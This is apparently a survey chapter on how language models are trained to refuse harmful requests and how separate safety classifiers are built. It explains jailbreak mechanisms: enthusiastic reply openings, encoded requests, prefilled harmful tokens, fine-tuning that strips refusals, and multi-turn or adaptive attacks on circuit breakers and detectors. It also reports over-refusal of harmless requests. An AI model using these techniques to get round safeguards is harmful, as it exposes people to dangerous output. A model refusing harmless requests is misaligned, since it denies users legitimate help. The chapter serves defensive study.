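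Average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. This gain is harder to interpret because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so any model that explains its refusal or suggests an alternative will score higher.

Human reviewers provide stronger evidence because they did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of answers from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

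On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two versions were equally safe. GPT-5 did much better than o3 on the same prompts, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That gap reflects all the differences between the two products, not just safety training.

*ALTSTEER (2026)* describes a growing body of research on training models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive as the model generates them, without changing which requests the model refuses.

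### Automated attacks and self-play

Training also requires difficult requests, which people are slow to write. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write attacks on another and used reinforcement learning to make the attacker more successful. They kept the target model fixed, and training against a fixed target does little to make an attacker try new methods once it has found one that works.

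Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this problem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. When they trained an attacker against a fixed model, the attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Their alternative, Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, trains a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time.

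Each round starts with a simple prompt, either harmful or harmless. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a harmful prompt to hide its purpose or a harmless one to make it look dangerous. It then plays the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. In each role, it writes out its reasoning first and cannot see its reasoning from the other role. The safety classifier WildGuard then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

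The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker's scores on both parts are the reverse. If each part is worth one point, the defender gets +2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for giving a harmful answer to one, and 0 for refusing a harmless prompt. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping the original intent of the prompt, and both roles get one for using the required format.

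Self-RedTeam's reward scheme conflicts with safe-completions in one case, when a model gives a harmless, informative answer to a harmful prompt. That answer gets +1 for avoiding harm and −1 for not refusing, for a total of 0, while a refusal scores 2. The scheme therefore trains models to refuse and does little to encourage partial help.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a result from game theory. They consider a simplified game in which the defender's gain is the attacker's loss and a bare refusal scores zero. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, the defender's average score must be at least zero because it could always refuse. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, so no prompt can do so at equilibrium. The guarantee covers only harm that the reward model detects, and training may never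 reach the equilibrium.

The table shows results before and after training, as percentages. Lower numbers are better on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, two collections of adversarial prompts. XSTest measures how many harmless prompts the model answers, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often its answers to ordinary requests beat GPT-4o's.

| Model | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | HarmBench: harmful answers | XSTest: harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2: win rate |
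|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 92.4 → 94.9 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed beforehand | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 98.8 → 92.0 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

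Every model became safer, and the four that started with their refusals intact also answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest prompts. Failure rates are still high, even on WildJailbreak, which supplied the starting prompts for training. The models are also small by current standards.

To measure what self-play contributed, Liu and colleagues trained the 14B model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. It then gave harmful answers to 51.4% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 27.2% after self-play. Both kinds of training made the model much worse at ordinary conversation, with AlpacaEval win rates of 21% to 23%. Adding examples of ordinary answers restored the win rate to 38.1%, but also raised the rate of harmful answers after self-play to the 37.2% in the table.

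WildGuard supplied the training reward and also scored some of the tests, so the models might have learned only to satisfy it. But Liu and colleagues also found improvements with other judges. An automated attacker that rewrites its prompt after each failure succeeded against the 14B model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

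Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use reinforcement learning to adapt attackers and defenders to each other.

### Harmlessness without harmful examples

To make refusals depend less on particular examples, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) left harmful requests out of the training data in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They instead trained the model on 66 statements about personality, teaching it to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express traits like malice or flattery. The idea is that a language model can take on many characters, and that strengthening a conscientious one will make the model refuse all kinds of harmful requests.

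Simple fine-tuning on 66 sentences would be easy to undo, so the researchers used latent adversarial training. For each statement x with correct response y, the software looks for a small change δ to the model's internal activations f(x) that makes the correct response as unlikely as possible. It then adjusts the model's weights to give the correct response anyway:

minimise over the weights: max over δ of loss(f(x) + δ, y)

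The attack takes place inside the model, so nobody has to write a jailbreak. Training took 5 to 10 minutes.

On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%, and that of the strongest automated attack fell from 27% to 0%. Across six other collections of harmful prompts, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The same training achieved little on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 40% to 34%.

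Le and colleagues also reversed the statements, so that the model agreed with the bad traits. One type of attack then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% on the original model and 6% on the model trained normally. The content of the statements therefore matters, at least for that attack.

The main objection is that the trained model refuses harmless requests. The trained Llama 3 model refused 97.3% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, and a model given older latent adversarial training, which does use harmful examples, refused 99.6%. Both models refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence that they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The new method did preserve other abilities better. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 73.7%, compared with 45.8% after the older training.

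### How OpenAI trains refusals in 2026

OpenAI now uses self-play on a far larger scale. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. *The Hacker News (2026)* quotes the company as saying it trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models. This took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to help train its products.

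GPT-Red specialises mainly in prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override those of the system's operator. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained using GPT-Red, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection.

OpenAI extended this kind of training to jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measured the model without the separate classifiers that guard the finished product.

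Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate progress. In the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check whether Astra had learned more than how to resist the attackers used in its training. It also ran tests in which unfamiliar attackers could adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors in these tests too, which is better evidence that the training carries over to new attacks.

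OpenAI still uses the approach behind safe-completions. Astra's general safety tests mainly measure the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow, whether or not the model refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has learned to apply a stricter standard to users the company has flagged as high-risk, and to refuse a wider range of their dual-use requests.

Trained refusals can weaken from one version to the next. In October 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biology classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that this variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in a similar test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused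 every request in the test. The variants with all production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

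## Why a model trained to refuse still answers some harmful requests

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely, but the model keeps much of the knowledge needed to produce them. Even an RLHF model trained to its optimum has some chance of giving a harmful answer. Most jailbreaks don't rely on this chance alone, though, and researchers have studied how safety training works to explain why they succeed.

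### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, the first of which they called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer, and adds a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Training to follow instructions makes the assistant likely to start with the phrase. Pretraining then makes a refusal unlikely, because people seldom agree eagerly and decline in the next sentence, so the assistant names the murderer.

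In a test on 32 harmful requests, an attack of this kind that used an enthusiastic phrase got GPT-4 to comply with 22%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 complied with 6%, close to the 3% for the same requests without an attack.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining teaches a model to read many languages, ciphers and file formats, but the examples that train it to refuse are mostly in ordinary prose. If the customer asks about the murderer in a cipher, the assistant may understand the question without recognising that it should refuse. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests when they came in a common text encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding.

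The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, which had informed the models' safety training. Yet for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4, and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Claude withstood all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack worked.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. A larger model still has to balance helpfulness against safety, and it acquires new abilities that safety training must cover. Developers have since closed some gaps. OpenAI's o1, for example, decoded a request in a cipher and refused it. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a combination of attacks can fall outside what a model's safety training covers, even if the model resists each attack separately.

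The evidence for the two causes is partly indirect because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not understood well enough.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even without safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with an apology and the beginning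 of a refusal.

To measure how far into an answer safety training reaches, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and the pretrained one:

D_k = KL(π_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only comply or refuse at each position. At the first token, the pretrained model might comply with probability 0.90 and the trained model with probability 0.01, which gives a divergence of about 2.2. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, their probabilities of continuing might be 0.90 and 0.88 respectively, which gives a divergence of about 0.002. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma was high over the first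 few tokens and much lower afterwards.

A model can learn to refuse by changing little more than the first token of its answer, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppressing the first token makes the entire harmful answer unlikely, even if the model would readily complete it from the second token on. Ordinary training data does little to correct this, because people who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. RLHF doesn't help much either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise.

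Getting a model past the first few words of its response removes much of the protection that refusal training provides. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and this rose to 57.0% when they supplied 40 tokens.

Their remedy was to train on "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. The loss was

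0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the model to give the refusal r after the request x and the first k tokens of the harmful answer h. The second preserves the model's original answers y′ to ordinary requests x′. Training on only 256 harmful requests reduced the failure rate from 57.0% to 4.5% when the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer. An attack that adds automatically optimised text to the request still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

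The improvement is weaker deeper into an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 model with this training on harmful answers that were already 500 tokens long. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary model almost never refused. Newer methods may remain effective further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that, on average across three models, suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

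### How later fine-tuning erases refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. The Gemma model with recovery training at first refused to continue a 100-token harmful answer in 90% of cases, but after 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions, it refused in 10%.

Deliberate removal takes even less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates to its weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens had changed most, so the researchers designed a fine-tuning loss that protects them. It multiplies each token's usual training signal by a weight:

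w_t = 2σ(β_t · [log π_trained(y_t) − log π(y_t)])

Here π_trained is the model before fine-tuning, π is the model in training, and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 if it is one of tokens 2 to 5, where β_t is 2, but still 0.89 if it comes after the fifth token, where β_t is 0.1.

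With this loss, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%. The model still learned ordinary tasks, though its accuracy on school mathematics reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company can impose this loss on customers who fine-tune models through its service, but someone with a copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) offers another explanation for why models lose refusals. It describes a stock refusal as an "outlier mode", a reply that is improbable under the pretrained model and barely varies with the request. According to the paper, the model learns the refusal as an isolated special case, which later training easily overwrites.

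Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening among its replies to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them. In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. The researchers also compared gradients, which indicate how strongly an example pushes the weights to change. In the model's output layer, the gradient size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence, and 7.3 for refusals written for each request.

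The group tested whether such specific refusals last longer by training three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. They paired the harmful requests with either fixed refusals or replies that explained what was wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned each model further on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this further fine-tuning.

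| Model | Fixed refusals | Request-specific refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

After the harmless fine-tuning, every model was safer with specific refusals than with fixed ones, but much of that advantage existed beforehand. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose more with specific refusals (30 points) than with fixed ones (26 points), and Mistral's rose by nearly the same amount with both. Only Llama 3 clearly kept more of its safety with specific refusals. It also did so after training on 7,473 school mathematics problems, which lowered its refusal rate from 67.7% to 34.2% with specific refusals and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed ones.

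Before the harmless fine-tuning, adding recovery examples to the fixed refusals lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers to 15.7% but raised Llama 3's to 77.4%, perhaps because the examples themselves contain harmful text. Preference training did not prevent the loss of refusals either. A Mistral model trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests before the harmless fine-tuning and 75.4% after it.

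A model that answers harmful requests may represent them differently from harmless ones. Linear probes on Llama 3's activations separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with about 99.7% accuracy, both in the pretrained model and after either of two kinds of safety training. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources, so the probes may have detected differences in topic or phrasing. The experiments also did not separate the effects of a refusal's length, variety and relevance to the request, and they covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

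### Circuit breakers

Another approach is to disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that every attack, whatever its form, must lead the model to represent harmful content internally. If training disrupts those representations, developers don't have to anticipate every attack.

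The method needs one set of harmful answers and another of text that the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and correct refusals. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference. Writing a_old and a_new for the activations of the two models on the same text, the losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(a_old, a_new))

other text: ‖a_old − a_new‖

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It starts at 1 because the two models are identical before training, and training pushes it towards 0 on harmful text. The harmful answer should then break down into a refusal or incoherent text. The second loss keeps the activations on all other text close to those of the original model. At first only the loss on harmful text counts, and by the end of training both losses have equal weight.

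On Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate across ten kinds of test, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. General abilities hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also tried a linear probe that stopped the answer when it detected harmful activations. At the same rate of mistaken refusals, attacks across five kinds of test succeeded an average of 9.0% of the time with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

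These tests used single-turn conversations, and later tests gave much less favourable results. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by directly optimising the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, needed only to converse with the model. Their automated attacks moved towards a harmful goal over several turns and succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. The researchers examined five successful conversations in detail. With the whole conversation as context, the activations for the final harmful answer mostly resembled those for harmless text, so the circuit breakers had few harmful-looking activations to disrupt.

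Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also reached 100% success with an attacker that used reinforcement learning to adapt to the defence. Circuit breakers still offer some protection against less determined attackers. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes them as effective against many text-based attacks and notes that they lower the quality of the harmful answers that get through. But attackers can optimise for a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations at the same time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) therefore describes testing against adaptive attackers as necessary for any credible claim of safety.

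### The case for a separate check

A classifier trained only to recognise harmful text avoids some of these weaknesses. It isn't also trained to help the user, so an attacker can't exploit a conflict between helpfulness and refusal in the same way. It can check the middle of an answer as well as the opening, and fine-tuning the protected model doesn't change the classifier.

In the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 500-token harmful answers to two separate safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The classifiers flagged 91% to 99.6% of the answers, while the Gemma model with recovery training refused to continue at most 61% of them. The test was fairly easy for the classifiers because the answers were openly harmful and not designed to escape detection.

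A classifier may share blind spots with the model it protects. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a classifier that cannot read a cipher will miss a harmful exchange written in it, even if the model understands it. They concluded that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Nasr and colleagues added that detectors have the same weaknesses as other neural networks. Their adaptive attacks evaded three of four prompt-injection detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

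Probes (small classifiers) that read the protected model's activations can make the same mistakes as the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes that recognised harmful single-turn text with over 99% accuracy but labelled much of the harmful text from multi-turn attacks as harmless.

The value of a second safeguard depends on how often both safeguards fail on the same attack. If each misses 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when they fail on exactly the same attacks. Karne found that monitors are better at flagging requests the model already refuses, which suggests that the failures partly overlap.

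## Training a separate classifier to flag harmful text

To build a safety classifier, developers write down categories of harm, obtain and label examples, and add harmless text that resembles the harmful kind. They then train a model on all of it and choose the score at which the system acts. For the bookshop's assistant, the forbidden category would be text that reveals the murderer, and the harmless text could include reviews that discuss every suspect without naming the culprit. Without such reviews in the training data, the classifier might learn to flag any mention of a suspect.

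In the early systems, people labelled nearly all the examples and wrote many of them. Language models have since taken over much of that work, and some methods need no new training when the rules change.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research picked a simple harm that people without special training could recognise. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe a system for continuing stories without injuring any characters. A language model takes three sentences of fan fiction and generates a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores the new sentence for harm, and if the score is too high, the language model generates another.

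The first training set had 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Contractors labelled each snippet, and the researchers counted "unsure" labels as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

The researchers then ran three rounds of attacks to find injuries that the classifier missed. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand and submitted those that described an injury but scored below 0.05. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the added examples.

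Contractors attacking the original classifier took 20 minutes on average to find an injury it missed by hand, and 13 minutes with the tool. Against the final classifier, they took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. The misses they found were also less blatant. In a small sample, the worst miss by the original classifier involved the loss of a hand, while the worst by the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and the researchers found more blatant injuries when they used the tool themselves. The contractors' results therefore make the final classifier look somewhat more robust than it was.

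The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written as attacks. Both rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, a threshold so low that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This did little damage, because the language model could propose another sentence, and people liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. Such mistakes matter more for an assistant, because a harmless question about chemistry may have no useful answer that so strict a classifier would accept.

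### Finding rare harm in real traffic

Redwood could select stories that were likely to contain injuries, but OpenAI's moderation classifier had to work on real traffic, where most kinds of harm are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. A person labelling random prompts would have to read about 2,500 to find one that involved self-harm.

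OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and labellers received a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI used their labels to train the next version, then repeated the process. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, about 40% of the texts chosen this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen texts.

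The classifier gave eight scores. Five were for broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three were for especially severe kinds of content, such as sexual content involving minors. The written definitions also covered what labellers should not flag, including sex education and hate speech quoted to comment on it.

When instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement and their labels were inconsistent. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions on disputed cases and audited the labels. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had rated as probably harmful. Auditing random texts would have revealed little, because a labeller who marked everything as safe would have been right almost every time.

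A classifier can also learn to flag harmless phrases even when its training examples are labeled correctly. In one public data set, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so a classifier trained on it could learn to flag the phrase by itself. To counter such errors, Markov and colleagues filled sentence templates like "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. These examples taught the classifier that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. With 69,000 of these curated examples, its score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 means perfect separation of hateful from harmless text.

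Adding uncurated synthetic data made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong. The researchers had a model write twice as many examples as they had labelled texts, and assumed that each example was harmful or harmless as requested. Labelled texts from real traffic helped most. Adding 60,000 of them to the public and curated data raised the score for hate from 0.551 to 0.843 and the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621.

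### Llama Guard

OpenAI's classifier had eight categories built into its structure, so a customer with different rules could not change them. Meta released a more adaptable classifier in December 2023. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, to read a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation and write its verdict as text.

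The instructions to Llama Guard contain the categories with a description of each, the conversation, the required format, and whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the next line. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Operators who want a score instead of a verdict can use the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word.

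Inan and colleagues built their training data from the opening prompts of the attacks Anthropic published with its red-teaming study. They discarded the original replies and had Meta's own models write new ones, some that complied and some that refused. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, and three-quarters of the pairs went into training. The set was small, and some categories had very few examples, with only 89 prompts about self-harm and 166 about illegal weapons.

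The researchers varied the list of categories during training so that the model would follow the list it receives instead of memorising six categories. Sometimes they removed categories unrelated to the example, and sometimes they removed the violated category and changed the label to "safe". For instance, the advice to steal a tiger would count as safe if "criminal planning" were not on the list. Operators can therefore shorten the list or write new categories without retraining the model, and can add two to four examples of each new category to the instructions.

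### Writing training data from a constitution

Llama Guard still depended on experts to label every pair. Anthropic had a model write the examples for its Constitutional Classifiers from a constitution, and the constitution's categories can also supply the labels.

The constitution has a list of restricted content and a list of permitted content. In Sharma and colleagues' version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and producing the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted list includes everyday tasks and ordinary chemistry, such as the uses of common medications. Some of the everyday tasks, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up agricultural production, share wording with the restricted list.

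The permitted list also includes forging an identity card and writing a computer virus, because the classifier is meant to detect only help with chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with other harms. Without these examples, the classifier could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

From the two lists, the researchers produce training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests that cover all the categories. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request.
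2. Another model removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes declines. A refusal that carried the label "harmful" would mislead the classifier.
3. Software and models vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the operator's instructions, applying known styles of jailbreak, or combining these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. Five languages and four styles, for example, would turn one request into 20 examples.
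4. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
5. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors, which helps to prevent false positives.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the data based on the permitted list and kept only the fixed pool of harmless text, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. Including the data improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful exchanges because developers limit how many harmless exchanges the system may block. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, developers have to raise the blocking threshold to stay within the limit, and the system then misses more of the harmful exchanges.

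The quality of the training examples also mattered. Data from the automated attacks in step 4 improved an early prototype, but the researchers left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. The supposedly harmless examples among the attacks were too close to the restricted categories and added noise, much as OpenAI's uncurated examples did in 2022. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing every generated attack on a helpful-only model and keeping only those that produce a harmful answer.

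Anthropic trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues' later system uses an exchange classifier that evaluates both together. Anthropic's request classifier works much like Llama Guard. It receives the request inside a fixed set of instructions and learns to generate the verdict as the next words. It also learns to flag requests that try to set up a secret code, because the answer classifier would receive only the coded text.

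Both classifiers started from a pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. Starting from the fully trained assistant gave worse results, probably because its safety training had already trained it on a different definition of harm. For example, it may classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only explosives related to chemical weapons. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all improved detection.

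To calibrate the system, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could block at most an extra 0.5% of multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

Expert questions are the harmless text that classifiers find hardest to distinguish from harmful text. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so the mistakes are at least partly due to limited ability in chemistry. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, adding wrongly flagged topics to the permitted list, generating new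 data and retraining the classifier also reduced false positives.

### Training the classifier to score unfinished answers

The answer classifier has to work while the protected model is still writing. It is a language model with an added layer that turns its activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises

loss = λ · L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that y is 1 is pₖ. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ is its weight.

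The simplest choice for pₖ is the score at token k, written sₖ. But in a finished product, the software stops the answer at the first score above the threshold, and low scores at later tokens cannot reverse that decision. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the current score with the highest score so far:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

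Suppose a harmless answer has four tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving aside the next-token term, the loss is about 1.6 when ω is 0. When ω is 1, the score of 0.7 also counts for the third and fourth tokens, and the loss rises to 3.7. The heavier penalty is appropriate because a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have cut off this harmless answer at the second token. If the answer were harmful, the same scores would give a loss of 6.6 when ω is 0 and 3.4 when ω is 1. The second loss is lower because the classifier flagged the answer at the second token and isn't penalized for lower scores afterwards.

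Training doesn't use the highest score from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then receive a training signal, which can make training unstable. A classifier that wrote its verdict in words, as the request classifier does, was more accurate than one with the added layer, but the layer made it simpler to score text as it streams.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) criticises the labels used to train these classifiers. Every part of a harmful answer is labelled "harmful", even an opening word like "The" that gives no information about what follows. Enough data partly corrects this, because many harmless answers also begin with "The", but each label is still a noisy guide to how dangerous the text is at that point.

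Kavumba and colleagues' classifier, StreamGuard, is trained on estimates of how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. At selected points in an answer, four language models write four continuations each, and an existing safety classifier scores all 16. The average score becomes the training target. For example, if 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. Producing so many continuations makes the training data expensive. Kavumba and colleagues could not compare StreamGuard directly with Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic has not released them.

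### Letting a model judge its own answers

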